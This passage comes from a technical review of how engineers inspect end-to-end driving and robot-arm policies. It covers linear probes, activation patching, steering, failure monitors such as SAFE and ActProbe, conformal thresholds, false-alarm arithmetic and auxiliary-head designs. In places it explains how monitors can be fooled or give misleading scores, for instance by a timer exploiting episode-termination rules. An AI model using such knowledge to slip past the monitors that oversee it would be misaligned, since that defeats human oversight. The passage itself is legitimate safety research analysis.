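The models also made little use of the order of the frames. When the researchers shuffled the four earlier frames, the probe's score for the car's own speed in Qwen3-VL fell only from 77.3 to 76.5%. Shuffled frames still show how much the view has changed, and the type of road is also a clue to speed. With a single frame, probes scored 56 to 62%. The speed a probe reads may therefore be partly a guess based on the surroundings, which would be wrong for a car going unusually fast down a narrow street.

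Winter and colleagues report NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 separately because it was already trained on driving. Its probe scored 60.7% for other vehicles' speed, compared with 41.1% for Qwen3-VL, and did about equally well on the car's own speed. Training on driving data may therefore help where the general models are weak. But the two models differ in other ways, and Alpamayo's training included data derived from nuScenes, which may have inflated its scores. The probes also covered only its vision and language layers, not the separate part that generates the car's path.

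In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues tested simpler facts with more control. They used the CARLA simulator to render sets of images that differed in only one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was there or which way she was walking. They placed the person or object at distances of 5 to 50 metres. They then trained linear classifiers on every layer of six models, each with fewer than 4 billion parameters and so small enough that a car's computer might run it.

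The classifiers could detect a pedestrian's presence almost perfectly up to 20 metres, and less well from 30 to 50. Detecting the pedestrian's direction was much harder. When the researchers averaged the representation over the whole image, the classifiers could not detect direction satisfactorily from any layer of any model, even at 5 metres. When the researchers kept the left and right halves separate, the image-processing layers of some models contained the direction at 5 metres, but later layers lost much of this information. The direction of bicycles, which are larger, was easier to detect at close range, but from 20 metres on, accuracy was close to chance for bicycles too.

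A probe on one of these models could probably detect the pedestrian 22 metres ahead in the opening example, but not whether she is walking into the car's path or out of it. The model tuned for driving did no better on direction. However, the test used still images, and a model that sees several frames might pick up direction from movement. A low score for a linear probe also doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network could store it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

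Some of the probes worked outside the simulator. The presence classifiers from CARLA were right 82 to 98% of the time on 168 real nuScenes photographs. All the pedestrians in those photographs were about 5 metres away, where the task is easiest.

### Putting the probe's speed into the braking calculation

In the earlier braking example, the car was travelling at 15 metres per second and the planner allowed for a speed error of up to 0.5 metres per second. The table shows what would happen if engineers replaced that allowance with the errors Winter and colleagues measured and changed nothing else.

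| Source of the speed | Error, treated as a limit | Reported distance at which braking must start |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation module | 1.8 km/h | 29.8 m |
| Probe | 4.7 to 5.8 km/h | 32.3 to 33.3 m |
| The model's words | 10.2 to 16.8 km/h | 37.4 to 44.1 m |

Allowing for the probe's error seems to take only about 3 metres of extra braking distance, but that figure relies on the mean error, which, as with the detector, doesn't limit how large a single error can be. Suppose the probe is off by 3 km/h in 90% of readings and by 30 km/h in the other 10%. The mean error is then 5.7 km/h, within the table's range. In one of the readings that is off by 30 km/h, the probe might show 54 km/h when the car is travelling at 84 km/h. If the car starts to brake 33.3 metres from the pedestrian, it will hit her at about 61 km/h.

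Large errors may also be more common in the dangerous direction. When Winter and colleagues probed for the car's speed three seconds ahead, the predictions were too low at high speeds. Penalising large weights tends to cause this because it pulls estimates towards the average.

Engineers could test a probe as they test a detector, by counting how often its error stays within a fixed limit. But retraining the policy can change what every hidden activation represents. The old probe may then give wrong readings with high confidence, so engineers have to fit and test it again.

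### When the position is readable and the gripper still misses

The clearest evidence that a policy can fail to use readable information comes from a robot arm. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, on a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks. In 300 attempts with rearranged objects, they measured how far the probe's estimate was from the target object's true position, and how far the gripper was from the object when it first closed.

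| Attempts | Probe's error | Gripper's distance from the object |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

When a grasp failed, a probe could still read the object's position from the policy's layers to within about 10 cm (the paper's text gives 12.4 cm), but the gripper closed roughly three times as far from the object. The researchers think the policy had memorised movements from its training and repeated them although the object had moved.

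Zhang and colleagues go further and place the fault "exclusively" in the part of the network that produces actions. Their numbers don't support that, because the probe's error also tripled in the failed attempts, and an arm sent to a point 10 cm from a mug might well miss it. The average distance also doesn't show whether the arm was repeating a memorised movement or reaching for the wrong object.

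Their probe is also nonlinear. It is a four-layer network with nearly 5 million weights, trained on 50,000 examples with true positions from the simulator, so it may have computed part of the position itself. The main finding still holds, because the information was available inside the policy and the arm went elsewhere. But the policy may never have put the position into a form that its later layers could use.

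The team then used the probe to correct the robot. If the gripper rises but the probe's estimate of the object's height doesn't, the software treats the gripper as empty and moves the arm back to try again. After a second failure in the same place, it marks a zone for the arm to avoid and applies a control barrier function, which adjusts the arm's movement just enough to keep it out of that zone. The success rate over all the altered tasks rose from 69.6% to 74.1%. Not all of this gain depends on the probe, because the software also detects an empty grasp when the gripper's fingers close completely. All the tests were in simulation.

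Vision-language models show a similar gap between what they encode and what they output. At 5 metres, one of the models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested was barely better than chance at naming which of a truck's indicators was flashing, although a probe on its last layer was almost always right. In the speed study, when the researchers put a false speed in the question, the models' accuracy fell well below chance, and their answers followed the number in the text even though the images contradicted it.

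A policy can also fail because it forms a prediction too late. Jeon and colleagues found that, in near-collisions, their driving policies often did not form a readable prediction of the other vehicle's movement in time. To fix this, developers would need to improve the prediction, whereas if the policy had made the prediction but ignored it, they would need to change how the policy uses it.

Evidence from a VLA that drives from camera images is harder to interpret. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased objects one at a time from 210 nuScenes scenes and traced the effect through Alpamayo 1, an earlier version of the model in the speed study. In about 17% of cases, the erasure had a visible effect at the point where the language model hands over to the path generator, but the path stayed about as accurate. In another 17%, the erasure had almost no effect at that point,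 but the path's accuracy changed.

These percentages don't measure how often the model ignores pedestrians, because the researchers called a change large if it was above the median for all cases, so half the cases had to count as large at each stage whatever the model did. A path can also shift without getting closer to or further from the human driver's. When the researchers repeated the runs with different random seeds, fewer than 6% of the objects kept the same rank by influence on the path. The study gives reason to suspect that some information in Alpamayo has no effect on its path, and that some effects bypass the part of the model the researchers examined.

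### Changing the representation to see what the policy does

A probe finds correlations, so it can rely on numbers the policy doesn't use. Suppose two numbers in a hidden layer, *z*₁ and *z*₂, always rise together when a mug is higher up. A probe can read the height from *z*₁ alone. If the layers that produce the action use only *z*₂, changing *z*₁ changes the probe's reading without affecting the arm. To find out what the policy uses, researchers have to change the hidden numbers and see whether the action changes.

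One way is *activation patching*, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) sets out step by step. Researchers run the policy on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the instructions "pick up the mug" and "pick up the bowl", and save the hidden values from both runs. They then repeat the bowl run, but at one layer and position they insert the values from the mug run. If *M* measures the output, for example how far the gripper moves towards the mug, the effect of that layer is

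*M*(bowl run with mug values inserted) − *M*(bowl run)

A large difference means the inserted values carry information that affects the action. Each layer and position needs its own run, so searching a large model thoroughly takes a lot of compute.

When inserted values redirect the arm, they may have changed which object the policy selects, or where it locates the object it had already selected. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) separates these explanations by patching the values for the instruction's noun and for the image independently. In one comparison, the second scene swaps the positions of two objects and also changes which of them is requested, so the correct target is in the same place as before. Inserting only the noun's values or only the image's values can then send the arm to the other place. Different swaps produce different patterns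 of movement, and the researchers can use these patterns to infer what the patched values represent.

*Steering* uses the probe itself. If the probe reads *w* · *x* + *b* from a representation *x*, researchers add a multiple of *w* to *x* and measure how the robot's behaviour changes. Buurmeijer and colleagues calculate the smallest change that brings the reading within a limit. When the reading *ξ* is above the maximum *ξ*ₘₐₓ, the change is

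*u* = (*ξ*ₘₐₓ − *ξ*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

Suppose a probe with weights (0.3, 0.4) predicts that the arm will lift an object by 14 cm, and the limit is 10 cm. Then ‖*w*‖² is 0.25, and *u* is −4 × (0.3, 0.4)/0.25, or (−4.8, −6.4). Adding *u* changes the probe's prediction by 0.3 × (−4.8) + 0.4 × (−6.4) = −4 cm. The formula guarantees only that the probe will now predict 10 cm, and the arm may still exceed that limit depending on how the rest of the network responds.

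In several tests, steering changed the policy's behaviour as intended. Buurmeijer and colleagues steered a real robot arm running a VLA called π0.5 towards picking up a full coffee mug by its handle, because grasping the rim puts a finger in the coffee. The unmodified policy used the handle in 14% of 50 attempts. A reworded instruction raised this to 46%, and steering raised it to 74%. When the robot had to choose between a banana and a metal fork to put in a blender, steering increased how often it chose the banana from 52% to 100%.

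Fifty correct choices in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, by the rule of three, and the researchers state that their method doesn't guarantee safety. A simple rule that restricted the commanded movement also worked well for limiting lifting height, and it required no access to the network's internals.

These results show that researchers can read a policy's upcoming behaviour and change it. The probes in these tests predicted the robot's next action, such as grasping the handle, rather than the mug's position, so the results don't show that the policy acts on an estimate of the world.

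Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, used probes for the state of the world to steer OpenVLA-OFT on a simulated task with two mugs and two plates, and got a much worse result. An ordinary probe read the white mug's height accurately (*R*² = 0.956 on new episodes). But when they steered along the probe's direction to raise the mug, it ended up a median of 2.2 mm lower than when they steered the opposite way. Of the seven quantities they tested, four moved the wrong way and one didn't move.

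Jeong and colleagues point out that being able to decode a quantity does not mean being able to control it. They had more success steering the policy with a direction that took its output layers into account. Their second kind of probe predicted how a series of movements would affect the mug. They then used the chain rule to work backwards through the output layers and find which changes to the hidden numbers would produce movements that raise it. Steering in this direction raised the mug by 12.9 mm. Across all seven quantities, the effect grew steadily with the strength of steering in 138 of 140 situations.

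The successful version is useful for adjusting a robot but is weak evidence about how the policy makes its decisions. Working backwards through the output layers finds a change that raises the mug whether or not the policy normally uses an estimate of the mug's height. Steering also did not change the policy's goal. When the researchers steered towards the yellow-and-white mug for 2.4 seconds, the gripper ended up 24.1 cm from it instead of 26.9 cm and was still heading for the white one.

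The closest experiment for driving is by Jeon and colleagues, who changed a network's estimate of the world and then looked at its plan. In one scene, the car should go straight while another vehicle drives alongside on its left. The network mispredicted the other vehicle, and the car's planned path curved away. When the researchers corrected the prediction inside the network, the path straightened. This is good evidence that the policy's planning depends on its predictions about nearby vehicles.

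However, the researchers read the plan with another probe, and they report fewer collisions for these decoded plans, not for a car driving with the corrected network. Their policies also received vehicle positions as inputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy that works from camera images forms and relies on such an estimate. A direct test would be to find the numbers that encode a pedestrian's position, change them to place her a metre closer to the car's path, and let the network drive. If the policy relies on that estimate, the car should brake or steer as it would for a real pedestrian at that position.

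## Can signals inside the policy warn of failure in time?

Engineers who can't recover a full state estimate from a policy might settle for a simpler warning that the robot is about to fail. In a modular car, a monitor can compare the camera's object list with the lidar's. An end-to-end policy usually provides no such lists, so its monitor computes a single risk score from the policy's hidden representation or proposed movements. When the score passes a threshold, the robot stops or calls for help. These scores separate good runs from bad ones fairly well on familiar tasks but do worse on new ones. Even a score with excellent reported results can cause too many false alarms to be usable.

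### How SAFE raises an alarm

Many later monitors build on the design in *SAFE* (2025), which works in five steps.

1. The researchers ran VLAs on several tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure. They didn't need to mark the moment when a run went wrong.
2. At every step, they saved the numbers in the policy's last layer, just before it outputs an action.
3. They trained a small network to convert these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and added up the scores over the run. Training pushed the total up in failed runs and down in successful ones.
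4. They ran the monitor on other successful runs and used the totals to set a threshold that changes over the course of a run.
5. In use, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the total exceeds the threshold for that moment.

The extra network has one or two layers and adds less than a millisecond per step.

The fourth step uses *conformal prediction*, a way of choosing a threshold with a known error rate. In its simplest form, the threshold is fixed. Suppose engineers have 19 successful runs and will accept a false alarm in 15% of successful runs. They record the highest score in each run, sort the 19 values from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the 17th. If a 20th run also succeeds, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 18th, 19th or 20th, so the probability of a false alarm is 3/20, or 15%. With *n*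 runs and an accepted rate *α*, the threshold is the value at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. SAFE applies the same idea to the whole curve of scores.

This guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the new run comes from the same mix of tasks and conditions as the calibration runs. A new task or a retrained policy can break that assumption. The guarantee also covers only successful runs, so a monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it while missing most failures.

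### New tasks and a real arm

SAFE measures how well the scores separate failures from successes using the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In simulation, SAFE averaged 0.81 on tasks it was trained on and 0.78 on new ones. The best alternative on new tasks, which compared the policy's internal numbers with stored examples, reached 0.74.

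The drop was much larger on a real Franka arm, where the AUROC fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on new ones. The team collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a door and unfolding a cloth, and kept three tasks back for testing. The researchers suggest that failures on such varied tasks have little in common. In simulation, one of the policies mostly failed by moving the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view, which is an easier pattern to learn.

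The team also calibrated the conformal threshold on familiar tasks but used it on new ones, so the exchangeability assumption was doubtful. In three of five sets of tests, the monitor raised more false alarms than the chosen rate allowed.

SAFE's alarms often came before a person watching the video would have stepped in. For one policy in simulation, the monitor predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. Nothing had gone wrong by then, so the monitor had probably learned to recognise starting scenes that the policy handles badly. That could help an operator decide whether to begin a task, but it is different from detecting a failure as it begins, such as a mug starting to slip.

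### A clock as a failure detector

Simulators often end a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failed run continue until time is up. A monitor that ignored the robot and raised an alarm after the usual completion time would then look very accurate. Where runs ended early on success, SAFE corrected for this by cutting all runs of the same task to the length of the shortest.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the effect matters by calibrating a plain clock the same way as FIPER, a published monitor. On a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.97 and FIPER scored 0.71 on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. In 816 new runs with NVIDIA's GR00T policy, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's score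 from 0.50 to 0.97.

The clock never did significantly better than FIPER on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, so researchers can partly correct for the problem by using such a measure. But when Li and colleagues added a visual monitor to one that already had the robot's state and actions, the AUROC rose by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 they had set in advance as a worthwhile gain.

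### Watching the proposed movements

Many robot policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. If each plan has 16 movements and the robot carries out eight, the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. ActProbe, a monitor that Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, built at Tsinghua University, checks whether the two plans agree. It computes two numbers:

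disagreement = (1/((*H* − *s*)*D*)) Σ ‖*a*(old plan) − *a*(new plan)‖²

size = ‖all movements in the new plan‖

Here *H* is the number of movements in a plan, *s* is the number the robot carries out, *D* is the number of values in each movement, and the sum runs over the overlap. The disagreement is large when each new plan differs greatly from the last, and the size is large when the policy commands large corrections. A small network combines both numbers with the elapsed time and the task description. Its threshold is the fixed conformal one described above, with a default *α* of 15%.

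ActProbe needs no access to the policy's internals, so an outside assessor could use it. Scored on the first quarter of each run, it averaged an AUROC of 0.74 on new simulated tasks, compared with 0.65 for SAFE. The first quarter of a long failed run lasts longer than that of a short successful one, so a method may still score well on this test by tracking elapsed time. Yang and Mokalla's *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* also found information about movement useful. In the VLA π0.5, the best predictor of failure was the confidence of a probe that reads the direction of the next action.

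Huang and colleagues then moved ActProbe from simulation to a real humanoid robot and two new picking tasks. In 11 of 24 trials, ActProbe correctly raised an alarm when the robot failed or stayed silent when it succeeded. SAFE did so in five. Flipping a coin would give the right answer in about 12, yet the paper presents the result as successful transfer.

### Why 0.97 can still mean mostly false alarms

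*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports the highest AUROC in this group of studies. Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe on one of OpenVLA's inner layers to recognise about the last 15 steps before a failure. Within failed runs, the probe's AUROC was 0.972. A monitor that measured how much the policy's actions varied when the image was slightly shifted scored 0.496, no better than chance.

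A second measure gave a less impressive result. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. If a fraction *π* of all steps come just before a failure, and the monitor flags a fraction *t* of those steps and a fraction *f* of the others, then

precision = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Suppose *t* is 90% and *f* is 5%. The table shows what happens in 10,000 steps as failures become rarer.

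| Steps just before a failure | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 3% | 270 | 485 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The AUROC is the same in all three rows because it depends only on the rates *t* and *f* at each threshold, not on how common failures are. The *AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages the precision over thresholds from strict to loose. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of positive steps, so this baseline falls as failures become rarer. Mahato and Ren's probe had an AUPRC of 0.352, which is far better than chance for such a rare event, but at many thresholds most of its flags would be false alarms.

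The test counted an alarm a hundred steps before a failure as false, even if the run was already doomed. This strict scoring matters less than the overlap between the training and test runs, which made the test easier. Both sets used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have recognised near-copies of runs it had already seen. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, and didn't retrain the probe, its AUROC fell to 0.689 and its AUPRC to 0.062. A third change, to the image's colours, caused no failures, so there were none for the probe to predict.

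They also set the warning threshold so that 5% of readings in runs with unaltered images would exceed it, and required two such readings in a row to trigger a warning. The probe still gave 3.32 warnings per run. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails with unaltered images too, but a robot that stopped at every warning would stop about three times per run, which is too often to be practical.

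### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A monitor that checks a policy ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it gives 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. To reduce this to one per eight-hour shift, engineers would need a false-alarm rate of about 3.5 per million checks.

Requiring three alarms in a row does not solve the problem, because false readings persist from one check to the next, just as a detector's misses do. If each false reading is followed by another 90% of the time, the 36 false readings an hour come in about 3.6 bursts, and about 2.9 of those last at least three checks, long enough to trigger the alarm.

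The rule also delays real warnings. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter in which a driving policy's monitor could intervene only after its signal stayed above a threshold for three updates in a row. The warning didn't last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

A conformal threshold limits false alarms per run instead of per check. At ActProbe's default limit of 15%, a robot that would otherwise complete 60 one-minute tasks an hour still stops unnecessarily about nine times an hour.

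How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked this out for a robot that responds to an alarm by stopping and starting the task again. If a fraction *p* of attempts fail and the monitor detects all of them, the highest false-alarm rate worth accepting is

*f*\* = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (time saved per detected failure / time lost per false alarm)

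Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts fail, stopping a failed attempt early saves 20 seconds, and an unnecessary restart wastes 70. A monitor that catches every failure saves 2,000 seconds, but about 29 unnecessary restarts, or 3.2% of the 900 good attempts, would cancel that saving. For the two strong VLAs tested in simulation, even a monitor that caught every failure would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0 to 3.3%. None of the real monitors, including one modelled on SAFE, beat never intervening in any of 15 comparisons, although they would have passed on the usual accuracy and timing scores in 61 of 75 cases.

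These losses include only time and restarts, and every failure in the data was a robot running out of time, so the result is better evidence about warehouse productivity than about safety. If a failed attempt could break a glass or injure someone, far more false alarms would be acceptable.

### Do the hidden numbers add anything?

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, trained linear probes on several VLAs to estimate how close a run was to success. To rule out the possibility that the estimates only reflected elapsed time, they compared pairs of moments from the same task and the same time step. Probes on π0.5 ordered about 92% of these pairs correctly.

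But probes on DINOv2 and CLIP, two general image models that have never controlled a robot, did nearly as well on the main prediction task. Much of the information is therefore visible in the camera image. On another benchmark, the probes' predictions for new tasks were worse than always guessing the average.

The probes did help π0.5 choose better actions. When the researchers sampled 16 possible movements, tried each in a simulator and picked the best using the probe and the simulator's reward, success at pushing a plate rose from 27% to 44%. Picking one of the 16 at random gave 34%. A real robot can't return to the same starting state to try all 16, so this is evidence that the probe provides useful information, but it is not yet a usable safety method.

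*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* gave a clearer answer for the driving planner VAD. A probe on VAD's hidden numbers predicted when its planned path would average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, with an AUROC of 0.868. A monitor that saw only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the hidden numbers didn't improve it. This test is partly circular because the planned path determines the error. The researchers therefore also predicted whether the path would come within a metre of another road user, which a monitor can't calculate from the path alone. Both monitors scored about 0.70. Engineers working with VAD therefore lose little by ignoring the hidden numbers, but neither monitor dependably warns of a near-collision.

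*Attribution* methods can be used to look for warnings in how a policy depends on its input. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) covered parts of six camera images and measured how much each part affected the planned path. They then summarised how concentrated the important parts were, reasoning that a plan based on one small patch of one image is fragile. Across three driving planners, these summaries predicted planned collisions with an AUROC of about 0.77, including on new scenes, while simple measures of the number and position of nearby objects reached at most 0.64. Of the 10% of plans flagged as riskiest, about 40% were among the 10% furthest from the human's path.

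The calculation takes 3 to 21 minutes for one moment of driving, depending on the planner, so engineers could use it to pick recorded scenes for closer study but not to warn a moving car. It has been tried only on recordings, where a "collision" means a planned path overlaps another object.

### How much warning does a robot need?

An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared stops in 2.5 centimetres. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to confirm an alarm, the arm moves another 10 centimetres first. An alarm a quarter of a second before contact is therefore early enough to prevent a collision with a shelf. Preventing a dropped glass from breaking is harder, because the glass falls 80 centimetres in only 0.4 seconds and stopping the arm doesn't help, so the alarm has to come before the gripper loses its hold.

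The car in the earlier braking example, at 15 metres per second, needs 26.25 metres to stop. At a steady speed it would cover that distance in 1.75 seconds, so the alarm must come at least 1.75 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian. A 0.2-second confirmation adds 3 metres, and each second of human response time adds 15. At 30 metres per second, automatic braking alone needs 90 metres, or 3 seconds of warning. An unnecessary stop is also more dangerous for the car, because another vehicle may be close behind.

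For a task such as stacking blocks, the deadline for a useful warning is the last moment at which the robot could still succeed. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) measures this deadline by resetting a simulator to successive moments of a failed run and letting OpenVLA continue four times from each. Researchers can then check whether a monitor warns before the deadline.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used a similar method on 66 failures of OpenVLA-OFT. In 14 of the failures, they found a moment from which the policy had at least an even chance of succeeding if it continued. They also tried a scripted recovery in which the arm pauses, puts down anything it is holding and backs away before the policy resumes. With both options, 34 failures had such a moment. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm could only have led to a restart or a call for help. A better recovery routine might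 therefore help more than an earlier alarm.

### What such an alarm can replace

A failure monitor can trigger a stop, as comparisons between modules once did, but it is much less useful for working out what went wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trained a probe to predict failures and name their type. On new simulated tasks, its top prediction of the type was correct 25.5% of the time, against 14.3% by chance. On a real robot, it was correct 54.3% of the time on familiar tasks and 21.7% on new ones, where chance was 20%. An alarm from such a monitor on a new task therefore gives an engineer little help in deciding whether to fix the robot's grip, its vision or its understanding of the instruction.

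A monitor can give a more specific warning if it reads a quantity with a known meaning. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a probe to estimate where the robot will try to grasp. It runs slower checks that need more computation only when this estimate doesn't match the target or the policy seems uncertain. If the probe's estimate is right, a mismatch means the arm is heading for the wrong place. General failure scores that use a policy's internal numbers, like other probes, need refitting for each policy, according to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

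Monitors like SAFE also learn from past failures. A robotics lab can collect examples by letting an arm drop mugs repeatedly, but researchers can't cause fatal crashes to collect data, so driving monitors learn from substitutes, such as a planned path that strays from the human driver's. Other monitors learn only from successful runs and flag anything unusual. The SAFE paper objects that a general-purpose robot constantly meets new tasks, and these monitors could flag the many it can do well.

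Neither kind of monitor works well when a policy fails without any internal sign of trouble. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat, its internal activations may look the same as they do on an empty road, and its successive plans will agree with each other until the collision. A monitor that reads only the policy has no separate detector to check it against.

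## Do auxiliary heads restore the lost inspection points?

Developers can also add an *auxiliary head* to the policy, which is an extra output trained with the policy to report something a person can check, such as a list of nearby objects. Engineers can test and monitor this list as they would the object list in a modular car. How much the list reveals about the car's next move depends on how the developers connected the head to the planner, and in some designs the planner never receives the list.

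### How a network learns several outputs at once

In a typical driving network, a shared encoder turns the camera images into a grid of learned features, with one cell for each patch of ground around the car. One head converts these features into boxes around objects, another converts them into a map, and the planner converts them into a path. Developers usually train all these parts together by adding up their errors. In *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the sum has four terms:

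*L* = *λ*₁*L*(map) + *λ*₂*L*(boxes) + *λ*₃*L*(path) + *λ*₄*L*(choice)

The map and box terms measure errors in the two readable outputs. The path term measures the distance between the planned path and the one the recorded driver took, and the choice term penalises the network for selecting the wrong one of several candidate paths. The weights *λ* set how much each error counts. The training program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce *L*. Because the encoder's parameters affect every term, training on box errors also changes the features the planner uses.

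No term in the training loss compares the boxes with the path. Suppose a training recording contains the pedestrian from the opening example, and the driver brakes for her. The network can reduce both errors to zero by outputting the right box and planning to brake, even if the planner is responding to the parked van or to the look of the street.

Some developers compare the list with the plan during training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) penalises paths that overlap the predicted future positions of other road users. Training could reduce such a penalty by moving the path away from a pedestrian, or by moving the predicted pedestrian away from the path. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in networks that draw maps. If the predicted pedestrian moves, the list and the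 plan would agree more often because the list had become less accurate. Developers can avoid this by letting the penalty adjust only the planner.

### Serial, parallel and bottleneck connections

Let *z* stand for the shared features, *h* for the head's readable output and *P* for the planner. Developers can connect them in three ways:

- **Serial:** plan = *P*(*z*, *h*). The planner receives the head's output as well as the features.
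- **Parallel:** plan = *P*(*z*). The head and the planner use the same features, but the planner never receives the head's output.
- **Bottleneck:** plan = *P*(*h*). The planner receives only the head's output.

The table applies them to the pedestrian 22 metres ahead.

| Connection | The head lists her correctly | The head misses her |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | The planner received her position but may not have used it | The planner may still brake, because the features may contain her |
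| Parallel | The features contained her position, but the planner may have used none of it | The planner may still brake, for the same reason |
| Bottleneck | The planner received her position and had no other source | The planner can't respond to her |

A parallel head is therefore little better than a probe at explaining an action, although its training also shaped the features.

A bottleneck restores much more. If the head's distance estimates are accurate to within 2 metres, engineers can reuse the braking proof, and they can test the planner separately on millions of invented object lists. But the bottleneck also brings back the information loss that led developers to abandon object lists.

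Bottlenecks can also leak information. If the head passes the planner scores instead of a yes or no, it can learn during training to encode information unrelated to pedestrians in small differences, such as 0.81 versus 0.83. An engineer would read both scores as "probably a pedestrian" and miss the additional information.

### UniAD and PARA-Drive

UniAD, which trains its chain of modules together, also predicts which patches of ground will be occupied. According to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), a learned planner uses the modules' features to plan a path, and an optimiser then pushes that path away from the patches UniAD predicts will be occupied. The occupancy map is readable and directly changes the path. An engineer could clear a pedestrian's patch from the map and measure how far the path shifts back. If the path doesn't move, the optimiser wasn't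 responsible for avoiding the pedestrian.

Huang and colleagues note that PARA-Drive, the parallel network from 2024, trains on all its tasks but runs only the planner when driving, which makes it considerably faster. A car that ran PARA-Drive this way would have no object list to monitor or log. Engineers could run the auxiliary heads later on saved camera images, but the output would show only what the shared features contained.

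Zhang and colleagues report nearly equal scores for UniAD (83.4) and PARA-Drive (84.0) on NAVSIM, a benchmark that takes recordings of real driving, simulates a few seconds of driving along the planned path, and scores it out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and comfort. This benchmark therefore gives developers no reason to prefer the chain that is easier to inspect.

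### The same object list, with better and worse driving

Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) studied the link between perception and planner more closely in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*. They built on PARA-Drive because its planner works independently of the other tasks. They kept the object-detection head and dropped the others, which had slowed the system without clearly improving its driving in early tests.

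The researchers first trained the encoder to detect objects from six cameras, then froze it and trained a planner on its features, which formed a grid of 100 by 100 cells. In some versions, they hid the cells furthest to the left and right. In others, they also merged square patches of cells into single cells. Each version then drove the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator with one difficult situation per route.

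| What the planner could use | Inputs | Routes completed successfully | Path error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell | 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| Edges hidden while driving only | 6,000 | 41.4% | 1.45 m |
| Edges hidden in training too | 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| Edges hidden, 2 × 2 patches | 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| Edges hidden, 4 × 4 patches | 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| Edges hidden, 5 × 5 patches | 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

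The detection head reads the full grid before any hiding or merging, and the encoder is frozen, so the object list for a given set of images should be almost the same in every row. Yet the success rate ranges from 36% to 57%, so an engineer who had only the list could not tell the best planner from the worst. The error on recordings wouldn't help much either, because it differs by only 2 centimetres between the first row and the best one.

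Hiding the edges without retraining added about 11 successful routes, so the full-grid planner had probably been using information there that made it drive worse. Holtz and colleagues suspect that it had memorised landmarks from its training routes. To investigate, they mapped its *attention*, the weight it gave each cell, and found high weights on scattered cells far from the car, some of them hidden from the cameras. In one scene the planner also gave the traffic light a high weight but still ran the red light, so high attention to an object doesn't show that a planner is responding to it correctly.

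People can't read the compressed layer, which the researchers call a bottleneck, because its 375 inputs are mixtures of learned features with no assigned meaning. Compression made the planner more reliable but no easier to inspect. With more training data and a different planning method, the final system completed 72.7% of the routes. It ran a red light in 19% of its failed attempts. In one case it did so after pedestrians had finished crossing, which suggests that it had learned to wait for the pedestrians rather than the light.

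### Planners that follow their own speed

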